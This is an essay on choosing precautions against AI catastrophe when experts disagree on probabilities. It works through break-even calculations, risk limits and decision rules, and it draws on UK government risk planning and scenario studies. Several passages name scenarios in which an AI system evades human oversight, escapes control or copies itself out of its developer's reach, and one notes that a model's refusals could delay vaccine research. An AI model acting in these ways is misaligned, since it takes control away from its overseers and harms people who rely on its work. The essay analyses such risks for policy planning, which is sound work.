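If one adviser puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% and another puts it at 10%, an official may not have to decide who is right. Under the maxim "hope for the best, prepare for the worst," the official would do the same thing in either case. The maxim can be written as an argument with four premises.

1. A very bad outcome is possible, and nobody can rule it out.
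2. Preparation would make it less likely or less harmful.
3. Preparation costs far less than the outcome would.
4. Nobody can prepare after it has happened.
5. Therefore, we should prepare now.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises without another premise about likelihood. For example, nobody can rule out a meteorite striking the national archive tomorrow. A reinforced roof would reduce the damage and cost less than the collection is worth, and nobody could build it after the strike. It would still be a waste of money because the strike is so unlikely.

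### The break-even probability

The *break-even probability* is the likelihood above which a precaution is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss that the precaution prevents)

An official pays for a precaution whether or not the disaster comes, but gets the saving only if it does. The expected saving is the probability of the disaster times the loss that the precaution would prevent. The break-even probability is the one at which the expected saving equals the cost of the precaution.

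Suppose a precaution costs USD 1 billion and would prevent 40% of a USD 500 billion loss. It would save USD 200 billion if the disaster happened, so it breaks even if the probability of disaster is 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

| Adviser's probability (illustrative) | Expected saving | Expected saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | USD 0.2 billion | −USD 0.8 billion |
| 1% | USD 2 billion | +USD 1 billion |
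| 10% | USD 20 billion | +USD 19 billion |

The advisers who estimate the probability at 1% and 10% should both support the precaution despite their disagreement. The official only has to judge whether the probability is above 0.5%, which is easier than estimating it precisely. An adviser who estimates it at 0.1% can consistently oppose the precaution, so the argument won't persuade everyone.

The result depends just as much on the other figures. In this table, each row changes one thing in the original case.

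| Change (illustrative) | Break-even probability | Adviser at 1% | Adviser at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Supports | Supports |
| The precaution prevents 4% of the loss, not 40% | 5% | Opposes | Supports |
| The loss is USD 50 billion | 5% | Opposes | Supports |
| The USD 1 billion is a yearly cost, and the forecast covers five years | 2.5% | Opposes | Supports |
| The precaution also brings USD 0.8 billion of everyday benefits | 0.1% | Supports | Supports |

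The share of the loss that a precaution would prevent is usually the least certain estimate, because nobody has tried the precaution against a disaster that has never happened. An official can instead calculate how effective the precaution would have to be to justify its cost. A USD 1 billion precaution against a USD 500 billion loss must prevent at least 20% of the loss to satisfy the adviser who puts the chance of disaster at 1%, but only 2% to satisfy the adviser who puts it at 10%. Engineers may be able to say whether 20% is plausible even if they can't give an exact figure.

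This argument does not require giving the worst case extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so. One is that nobody can assign precise probabilities, so we should decide as if they were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know the odds. Someone who accepted neither reason would still pay USD 1 billion to avoid an expected loss of USD 2 billion. The official needs a further principle only if the probability seems to be below the break-even point, or if nobody can tell whether it is above or below.

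### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to supply that further principle. In its weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against a serious threat. Governments adopted a version of this, limited to cost-effective measures, at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. In the strong version, uncertainty is itself a reason to act, so if nobody can rule out serious harm, we must take serious steps to prevent it.

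The weak version rules out very little. A minister who accepts it can't refuse to pay for better containment of AI tests merely because nobody has proved that a model would escape, but can still refuse because it costs too much. The strong version does require action, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that it requires too much. Almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a principle that forbids such risks forbids almost every option. It would stop a hospital from using a diagnostic AI tool that might fail thousands of patients, and also from withholding the tool, because patients might die of illnesses that doctors had missed. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

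The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in 2006. He borrowed conditions that John Rawls had set out for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The principle applies when:

1. decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have;
2. they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
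3. the other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.

Gardiner also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, says everyone who works on it seems to agree on this. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that many writers deny there is a single precautionary principle, but that more and more of them advocate one for possible catastrophes.

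Everyday fraud fails the first condition because its odds are close to known. Loss of control of an advanced AI system meets the first and third. Whether it meets the second depends on the precaution. A company that pays for better containment gives up some money and a few weeks. A government that halts all work on advanced AI also gives up any medical advances the work would have brought, and people who expect those to be large do not "care little" about them. Gardiner's conditions therefore support containment much more strongly than a halt.

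*There is no core to precaution* objects that no single rule or formula can capture precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation match our judgements better than Gardiner's principle does. Officials can reasonably take this view, because their budgets pay for practices. Governments already use the practice of planning for a reasonable worst case.

### Planning for a reasonable worst case

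The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Specialists from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the scenario. Officials score its impact from 1 to 5, based mainly on its most severe consequences, and place its likelihood in one of five bands.

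One scenario is "Disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. It assumes that half the population falls ill. The government gives it the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. The government says the true share infected could be higher or lower, so the 50% is a planning figure, not a forecast. A hospital manager can use that figure to estimate how many staff might be absent.

The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because malicious threats change faster. The two sets of likelihoods are therefore not directly comparable. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a likelihood of 5–25% over two years would be about 12–51% over five. The labels are also unreliable, since the guide calls the 5–25% band "High" while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* calls it "highly unlikely".

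In the 2026 edition, AI appears mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The government classes it as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it separately from *acute* risks such as floods and terrorist attacks. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how AI affects it. The guide's example is cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch by automating them. New scenarios include attacks on data infrastructure, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government gives the attack on data infrastructure a 5–25% likelihood and expects up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

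In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He made no commitment, but said that the science department's separate AI risk register already included such scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide's account of what changed in July mentions no such scenarios.

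The chronic label suits AI's gradual effects on jobs or public trust, but not an attack by AI agents that spreads within hours. The government has since moved towards treating such an attack as an emergency. The Cabinet Office's October press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), describes new work on responding to incidents involving AI agents, which it warns could unfold faster and more widely than those governments usually plan for.

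### How the panel's 10% compares with limits for dams, aircraft and nuclear power

Governments can only prepare for a new virus, but they can refuse to license a dam or a reactor, so regulators set limits on the risk that such projects may impose. In Britain the word "tolerable" entered this field through nuclear power. According to the HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator), Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the planned Sizewell B power station recommended publishing guidelines on tolerable risk. Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie any evaluation of the risk.

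Regulators now sort risks into three regions. Risks in the lowest region are *broadly acceptable*. Those in the middle are tolerable if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the effort of reducing them further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Risks in the top region are *intolerable*, and the HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, says the operator must reduce them "almost irrespective of cost".

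The table converts several limits to the Delphi study's five-year period. The aviation and nuclear limits come from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of how far standard risk management fits the most advanced AI.

| Activity | Limit | Probability over five years at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation: failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 0.0015% for an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year (illustrative) |
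| UK nuclear power: risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | 0.05%; 0.0005% |
| US Bureau of Reclamation dams: failure | Case for action grows above 1 in 10,000 per dam per year | 0.05% |
| UK chemical sites: an accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per site per year | 0.1% |

The Delphi panel gave 18 of its 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes additional measures. A 10% chance is 100 times the limit for a chemical site and 200 times the upper limit for a nuclear plant. Neil Thompson, a co-author, says in the study's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) that such risks would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. Saeri and colleagues write that the risks would also be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, which would probably require mitigation.

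The comparison has three problems. First, the limits apply to a single plant, dam or aircraft, while the panel's figure covers AI everywhere. If 400 dams each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in five years would be about 18%. Second, the panel's threshold includes harm that builds up gradually. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so cars would almost certainly pass the panel's threshold for deaths, yet no government bans them. Third, engineers can test valves and count failures, but the 10% summarises opinions.

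The ratios of 100 and 200 are meaningless because of these problems, but the risk is still not tolerable. A dam failure rarely kills more than thousands of people, and a licensing authority would be very unlikely to approve a single project with a 10% chance of killing a million. The comparison would have been fairer if the panel had estimated the chance of one sudden event from one developer's systems.

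An official who accepted the comparison would have to do more than mitigate the risks. The panel thought that each of the 24 risks would still have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after pragmatic measures, which is 50 times the limit for a chemical site. Taken literally, the rule for intolerable risks would then require stopping the activity, whatever the result of the break-even calculation. This conclusion is much stronger than the one the maxim supports.

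AI has no agreed limit of this kind. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this gap lets AI developers use the language of safety for thresholds that nobody can verify. Companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, rather than limits on the probability of harm. The AI company xAI, for example, has a policy of applying extra safeguards to requests that pose a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or USD 1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policy 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because it never defines "non-trivial".

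Some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If every release were 10% riskier than the last, each increase would look small, but after ten increases the risk would be 2.6 times as high.

Medical regulation offers a more useful model. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed. A regulator could estimate the same three things for an AI system used in hospitals, but not yet for an AI takeover.

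### Precautions have costs and victims

A precaution can hurt people. If a model refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, it may delay a vaccine researcher's work and harm patients who would have had the vaccine sooner.

The official can include these costs in the break-even calculation. Suppose the USD 1 billion precaution also delays medical benefits worth USD 4 billion. The total cost is then USD 5 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The adviser who estimates a 10% probability still supports the precaution, but the adviser who estimates 1% now opposes it. The maxim makes expert disagreement irrelevant only when the total cost of a precaution, including delayed benefits, is low.

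The calculation also treats a dollar lost by one person as equal to a dollar saved by another. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends cost-benefit analysis but also says that decision-makers should involve the public and understand what worries people and why. This makes sense for AI because the researchers or small companies that a restriction burdens may not be the people it protects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can put a price on the harms. Officials should therefore distrust a precaution that only narrowly passes a cost-benefit test.

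### Remedies for different worst cases can conflict

The UK government's October announcement contains a conflict of this kind. The government is extending a programme that uses advanced AI to defend its systems, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The same announcement covers preparation for AI systems that evade human oversight. An official who fears hackers most would give the defensive AI wide access to government networks, while one who is more afraid of losing control of AI would limit that access as much as possible.

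Conflicts like this can often be solved by changing the design. The AI could search a copy of the software for flaws and report them to engineers, who would make the repairs. This would be slower than letting the AI change live systems, but it would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the danger.

Some conflicts are harder to solve. A model is either available for anyone to download or it isn't, and some people fear the first outcome while others fear the second. The argument for preparing for the worst can't settle this dispute because it supports both sides. The official has to estimate how much harm each option prevents and how much it causes, as with any other policy.

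Worst cases can also happen together. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee said that the UK was "seriously underprepared for major, interconnected threats". IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports that the committee found many plans deal with one emergency at a time and neglect several at once. A hospital might plan to run on generators in a power cut and order fuel online, but a cyberattack during the power cut would stop the orders, and the generators could run out.

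### Tiny probabilities of vast losses could dictate everything

As the possible loss grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero. If the loss were USD 500 trillion, more than four years of the world's economic output, the USD 1 billion precaution that prevents 40% of it would break even at a probability of 1 in 200,000. Anyone who can describe a bad enough disaster could then claim part of the budget.

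The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, it is also enough to justify rejecting that precaution, which could itself cause a catastrophe in the long run. A pause in AI research, for example, might delay the discovery that would have stopped a future pandemic. The argument therefore supports both acting and not acting.

The usual answer is to require a realistic possibility, as Gardiner and Hopster do, or to leave out highly unlikely extremes, as the UK government does. An official can test whether a possibility is realistic by asking for a mechanism with checkable steps and evidence that at least one has occurred. The formula also offers some protection, because people who know very little about a disaster rarely know how to prevent it. If the precaution prevented only 0.001% of the USD 500 trillion loss instead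 of 40%, it would save USD 5 billion and the break-even probability would be 20%.

The main scenarios for AI catastrophe don't depend on probabilities as small as 1 in 200,000. After weeks of argument, the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project still put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, 240 times as high. So the objection is a good reason to ignore far-fetched scenarios, but not to ignore loss of control. But if most of the expected harm lies in a very unlikely scenario, a planner who considers only reasonable worst cases will never prepare for it.

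### Planning for the extreme can neglect the ordinary

Preparing for one dramatic scenario may leave a government unready for what actually happens. Britain spent years planning for an influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus. Its official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Spending on rare disasters also leaves less money for common harms.

A precaution that passes the break-even test is worth doing, but other spending may still deserve priority. Suppose a USD 100 million programme would prevent 5% of USD 20 billion in yearly fraud, saving USD 10 for every dollar spent. The USD 1 billion precaution saves USD 2 per dollar if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, and USD 20 per dollar if it is 10%. Both advisers think the precaution is worth its cost, but the first would fund the fraud programme before it and the second would not.

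The conflict is smaller when the same preparation is also useful in ordinary years. The UK government plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and expert teams that it can use whatever the cause. A hospital that has practised working without its computers can cope with an outage caused by a criminal gang, a faulty update or an AI agent. In the earlier table, everyday benefits of USD 0.8 billion cut the break-even probability from 0.5% to 0.1%, which is below the median sceptic's estimate.

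### Precaution can concentrate power

Companies that already have lawyers, security teams and government connections can most easily get a licence to build advanced AI. Inspectors with access to every laboratory would also give great power to the state that employs them. Saeri and colleagues quote a panellist who calls power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The panel gave power centralisation an 11% chance of catastrophe even after pragmatic measures. This suggests that the panel did not expect precautions to solve the problem, though it doesn't show that precautions cause it.

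An official can include this effect in the calculation. Suppose a restriction on releasing models costs USD 1 billion and prevents 40% of a USD 500 billion loss from misuse. It also raises the chance of a USD 500 billion loss from concentrated power by half a percentage point, which adds USD 2.5 billion to the expected harm. The break-even probability of the misuse loss becomes 3.5 ÷ 200, or 1.75%. The adviser who puts that probability at 1% should now oppose the restriction, and the adviser who puts it at 10% should still support it. The half-percentage-point estimate is the hardest figure to defend, and people who distrust governments will choose a larger one.

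Failing to prepare can also concentrate power. A government without a plan is likely to take broad emergency powers in a hurry when disaster comes. If parliament has already agreed what ministers may do, for how long and who can stop them, the response has limits. Restrictions can also include an end date, rules that small companies can meet, and inspectors who answer to more than one body. These safeguards reduce the danger but do not remove it, because a government can renew a temporary power.

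### Preparations that survive the objections

A preparation avoids all five objections if it is cheap, helps in ordinary years, works against a realistic danger, doesn't make another worst case much worse, and gives nobody new control over who may build AI. The preparations in the table come closest to meeting these conditions.

| Preparation | Benefit if no AI catastrophe comes | What could still go wrong |
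|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws and keeping backups in hospitals, water companies and power grids | Fewer ordinary break-ins and outages | AI tools that help with the work could misbehave |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Lessons from everyday failures | Companies may hide incidents to avoid blame |
| Emergency plans and exercises that cover several crises at once | Better responses to floods and power cuts | Planners may practise the wrong combination |
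| Secure containment for tests of advanced models | Protection for outside companies | Small developers may struggle to pay for it |
| Monitoring for outbreaks and spare capacity to make vaccines | Defence against natural pandemics | Governments may cut the money in quiet years |

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes a detailed case for the second of these. It groups AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens because the worst case in each field could quickly kill thousands of people. The other three fields offer models for handling incidents. Near misses are especially valuable for AI because they provide evidence about rare disasters before one occurs.

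The UK government has said it will look at near-miss reporting, but it has promised little so far. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, says the October announcement contains no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. Reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, in which case the government could miss incidents inside AI companies, such as the OpenAI test where July's attack on Hugging Face began.

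Most of these preparations limit the damage after something has gone wrong. They would probably prevent a fair share of the loss from a cyberattack or a pandemic, but very little of the loss from an AI system that nobody could ever stop. Of the measures in the table, only containment and near-miss reporting work early enough to help with that danger. An adviser who fears loss of control above all will therefore want stronger measures, such as compulsory testing before release, licences or a pause. Those measures may be justified, but they are expensive and give somebody power. The official can't adopt them on the maxim alone and has to decide whether the probability of losing control is closer to 1% or 10%.

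## Choosing between actions when the probabilities are disputed

An official who cannot tell whether the chance of losing control of AI is closer to 1% or 10% still has to approve or reject programmes this year. The break-even probability deals with one precaution against one danger, so comparing several actions across several dangers requires a more general rule. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, offers four useful ones. Expected value needs a probability for every possible future, while maximin and minimax regret need none. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, tests each action in a large number of futures before anyone debates how likely those futures are.

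Officials who agree on the facts can still choose different actions if they use different decision rules. The table gives the loss from each of three actions in each of three futures. *Waiting* means adding nothing to existing policy. *Broad measures* are cheap preparations that help against many dangers, such as backups, incident reporting and secure test facilities. *Strict limits* are licences and caps on the most advanced models.

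| Illustrative losses | Slow and diffuse harm | Serious misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Broad measures | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Strict limits | 40 | 42 | 40 |

Each figure is the harm that still happens plus the losses from the action itself, including any benefits people go without. The table leaves out harm that none of the three actions would prevent, so the 0 doesn't mean the first future is harmless. The figure for strict limits is about 40 in every future because people always lose the benefits of the banned models.

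### Expected value

To find an action's expected loss, the official multiplies its loss in each future by that future's probability and adds the results. Suppose a calmer adviser gives the three futures probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and a more worried adviser gives them 60%, 25% and 15%. With the calmer adviser's probabilities, the expected loss from waiting is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.2.

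| Illustrative expected losses | Calmer adviser | More worried adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 5.2 | 25.0 |
| Broad measures | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Strict limits | 40.2 | 40.5 |

To minimize expected loss, the calmer adviser should wait and the worried one should choose broad measures. Expected value uses every figure in the table, and someone who makes many such decisions with accurate probabilities will lose least on average by following it. The case for it is weaker here because the advisers dispute the probabilities.

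The official may not have to settle that dispute. If the two serious futures together have more than a one-in-six chance, broad measures are better than waiting, however that chance is split between them. If together they have less than a one-in-twelve chance, waiting is better. The split matters only when the combined chance is between those two figures. An official who would rather judge the advisers than the futures should wait only if the calmer adviser has at least an 89% chance of being right.

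### Maximin

*Maximin* means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. Abraham Wald studied it in 1950, according to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The worst result is 100 for waiting, 45 for broad measures and 42 for strict limits, so an official who follows maximin picks strict limits.

The official needs only the worst loss for each action, and the rule suits choices that meet Gardiner's conditions for precaution.

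In the example, though, strict limits improve the worst result by only 3 units, while their losses are 35 units higher than those of broad measures in the slow future and 27 units higher under serious misuse. Their expected loss would be lower than that of broad measures only if the probability of loss of control were at least 84%. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, concludes that maximin decisions are often too conservative for this kind of reason.

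Maximin also cannot rank actions when the worst future is equally bad whatever anyone does. If the official added a fourth future in which no policy could have stopped a system from escaping, with a loss of 100 in every row, all three actions would have the same worst result. Maximin would then rank them equally, even though they still differ greatly in the other three futures.

### Minimax regret

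An action's *regret* in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available action would produce in that future. Under serious misuse, for instance, waiting loses 40 and the best action loses 15, so the regret from waiting is 25. *Minimax regret* means choosing the action whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

| Illustrative regrets | Slow and diffuse harm | Serious misuse | Loss of control | Largest regret |
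|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Broad measures | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict limits | 40 | 27 | 0 | 40 |

Broad measures have by far the lowest maximum regret. To calculate this, the official needs the full table of losses but no probabilities. A future that no action can improve adds no regret, so it can't distort the choice as it does under maximin. Regret is also close to what a public inquiry would examine afterwards, which is how much better the government could have done with the options it had.

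Climate economists have used the rule for years. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines it with expected value. The study averages over uncertainty about the numbers inside a model. Where experts disagree about which model is right, it keeps the rival models separate and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. The result favours faster cuts in emissions.

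An official can treat two advisers in the same way, as rival models. If the calmer adviser is right, broad measures have an expected loss 1.4 units higher than waiting. If the worried adviser is right, waiting has an expected loss 11.5 units higher than broad measures. The official's maximum regret is therefore 1.4 with broad measures, 11.5 with waiting and 35 with strict limits. This method uses the advisers' knowledge about the futures without requiring the official to judge which adviser to believe.

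Minimax regret is flawed because adding an option nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose someone proposes a complete halt to advanced AI, with losses of 90, 90 and 0. Its largest regret is 90, so it loses. But the best possible result under loss of control is now 0, which raises the largest regret of broad measures to 45. The largest regret of strict limits stays at 40, so strict limits now win. An official who uses the rule should therefore list only options the government could realistically adopt, and be suspicious of an adviser who insists on adding an extreme one.

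### What one changed figure does

Nobody knows losses like these to the nearest unit, so the official should find out how large an error would change each choice.

| Rule | Choice | Illustrative change to one figure | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, calmer adviser | Waiting | Broad measures lose 3 in the slow future instead of 5 | Broad measures |
| Expected value, worried adviser | Broad measures | Broad measures lose 25 in the slow future instead of 5 | Waiting |
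| Minimax regret | Broad measures | Broad measures lose 81 under loss of control instead of 45 | Strict limits |
| Maximin | Strict limits | Broad measures lose 41 under loss of control instead of 45 | Broad measures |

The case for waiting and the case for strict limits each depend on a difference much smaller than any realistic margin of error. Only a large error would reverse either of the two calculations that favour broad measures. This is a better reason to choose broad measures than the count of two out of four, which slightly different figures could easily have changed.

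### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses computers to do a larger version of changing one figure at a time. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were working separately at RAND on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Neither problem could be forecast reliably, so they looked for actions that would do "a reasonable job" of meeting the decision-makers' goals, compared with the alternatives, whatever happened. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a best-estimate future. RAND now uses the method to plan for water supplies, energy and coastal protection.

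The analysts begin with the goals, the candidate actions and the disputed facts. They use a computer model to calculate how each action would turn out under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions about those facts. Then they look for the conditions in which the most promising action fails, revise it to deal with those conditions, and run the model again.

The last step is the main advantage over the other three rules, which only choose from a fixed list. In the loss table, broad measures do badly only under loss of control. Suppose engineers could add stronger containment that adds one unit of loss in each of the first two futures but cuts the loss under loss of control from 45 to 30. The losses would then be 6, 16 and 30. The improved measures would be the best choice under maximin, minimax regret and the worried adviser's expected value, though the calmer adviser would still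 prefer to wait.

The method requires the official to have a model that links actions to results and a standard for what is acceptable. The choice of standard can determine which action does best. If a loss of up to 20 is acceptable, broad measures succeed in two of the three original futures, waiting in one and strict limits in none. If a loss of up to 42 is acceptable, strict limits succeed in all three and broad measures still in only two.

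Analysts also have to be careful when they report that an action "succeeds in 80% of futures", because that figure depends on which futures they chose to simulate and is not a probability. If they split the slow future into three versions, waiting would succeed in three futures out of five instead of one out of three, even with no new evidence about AI.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance needs this approach because parties who plan around a forecast either can't agree on it and do nothing, or agree and are unprepared when events turn out differently. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, writes that the method could help experts, officials and the public talk to each other again. That seems plausible, since two people who disagree about the odds of a cyberattack can still agree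 that a plan would fail if the attack came during a power cut.

### What tests of AI policy have found

Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, applied the method to automation. His model separates *horizontal* automation, in which machines take over tasks that people do, from *vertical* automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. He simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures, which differed in how fast automation spreads, how much productivity improves and how strongly tasks complement one another. He compared the packages by growth in income and inequality, by regret, and by how often they reached a given goal.

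In Sytsma's analysis, the best packages for every goal included strong incentives for vertical automation. Whether to encourage horizontal automation too depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads on its own, so officials can investigate those two questions before deciding. Sytsma suggests moderate constraints on horizontal automation if the aim is to keep growth at its historical rate while managing inequality. But he measured only income and inequality, so we can't tell from his results whether the same incentives would make misuse or loss of control more likely.

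The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, covered a wider range of dangers but relied on judgement instead of simulation. For CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026), seven staff independently assessed more than 40 policy options against five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement. CFG kept 20 options that did well across all five, including AI-powered cyber defence, research on AI safety, and pay close to industry levels for technical experts in government.

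Selecting options in this way removes any measure that is valuable in only one future. A plan for regaining control of an escaped system might be worth more than all the other options in a takeoff and nothing in a plateau, so it would probably fail CFG's test. CFG warns governments not to pick from the list, because the options depend on one another, but its staff scored each option separately, and CFG admits in an annex that this method doesn't capture the dependence. A government that can afford only half the list therefore can't tell from the scores which half would work without the rest. The rankings also look unsettled, since the report's summary and conclusion each name six very urgent options but share only four.

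Other groups have concentrated on work and public finances. In July 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought together 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how they looked for actions worth starting now in both a "Slow" future, where disruption is gradual, and a "Fast" one, where jobs disappear faster than new ones emerge. In discussions about the United States, participants more strongly supported taxing the wealth AI creates, reforming unemployment insurance and expanding training.

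Even so, many participants worried that these measures might not match the disruption of the Fast future. An action can be worth taking in every future and still be far too small in the worst one. In the loss table, broad measures have a regret of only 5 under loss of control but still lose 45. Participants discussing the United States generally gave training priority in both futures, while those discussing the rest of the world were more likely to see it as most relevant in the Slow one.

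Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the effect of AI on the US federal budget in four scenarios. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios because they found doing so "exceedingly difficult". In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy, and everyone's income rises in proportion. Federal debt after 30 years is then 39 percentage points of GDP below the official projection of 175%. They warn that part of this gain could prove illusory because it assumes that spending on many programmes would shrink as a share of the economy, which politicians have usually not allowed. A finance ministry that promised the money in advance would be relying on the scenario coming true and on politicians restraining spending.

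The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios for government officials to use, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and deliberately gives no likelihoods. It also leaves out any response by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies in the scenarios, but it doesn't report the results of such tests. A forum post from the same year, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, calls most AI scenarios "much more illustrative than comprehensive". Of the work described here, only Sytsma's covers thousands of futures.

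A single detailed scenario can still expose a bad policy with little effort. The AI Futures Project, known for the forecast *AI 2027*, recommends writing a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. According to its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, many proposals for dealing with very advanced AI run into difficulties at this step. An official could ask for such a story with every funding request. The story would help show whether the policy can work, though a good writer may be able to make a weak policy look workable.

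### Outcomes that nobody listed

All four rules compare actions only in the futures that someone has thought of. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* describes decision theory as the study of "known unknowns", not "unknown unknowns". The worried adviser's probabilities for the three futures, 60%, 25% and 15%, add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of anything else. Maximin uses only the results in the table, which may not include the worst one possible.

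Suppose an official later realises that strict limits could leave most AI in the hands of a few licensed companies, and adds this as a fourth future with illustrative losses of 20 for waiting, 25 for broad measures and 90 for strict limits. The worst result of strict limits is now 90 instead of 42, so broad measures become the maximin choice. The official could not have seen from the original table that the most cautious choice depended on leaving this future out.

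A list of possible futures may leave out cases that fall between the ones it includes. Mengesha gives examples that the safety policies of the leading AI companies don't cover. In one, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous the situation is. In another, a cyberattack ends up disabling the safety procedures of a biology laboratory.

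Building scenarios can also remove possibilities. For its first set, the Government Office for Science combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 futures. It eliminated those that seemed implausible or incoherent, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. After reviewers' comments, the 2026 edition separated job losses from the spread of AI, which the earlier version had mixed. That change alone would double the number of combinations to 64, but the new edition still has five scenarios. Five may be as many as a department can use, so officials should keep a record of the rejected ones. Dynan and colleagues do something similar by naming outcomes they left out, such as AI having little effect on the economy, or raising the productivity of lower earners most.

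The official can at least calculate how much a choice depends on the list of futures being complete. Suppose each adviser reserves a 10% chance for unlisted futures and scales down the other probabilities in proportion. By the worried adviser's figures, broad measures would remain better than waiting unless they were more than 103 units worse in the unlisted futures. For comparison, the largest loss in the table is 100. By the calmer adviser's figures, waiting would stop being the better choice if it were only 13 units worse than broad measures in those futures.

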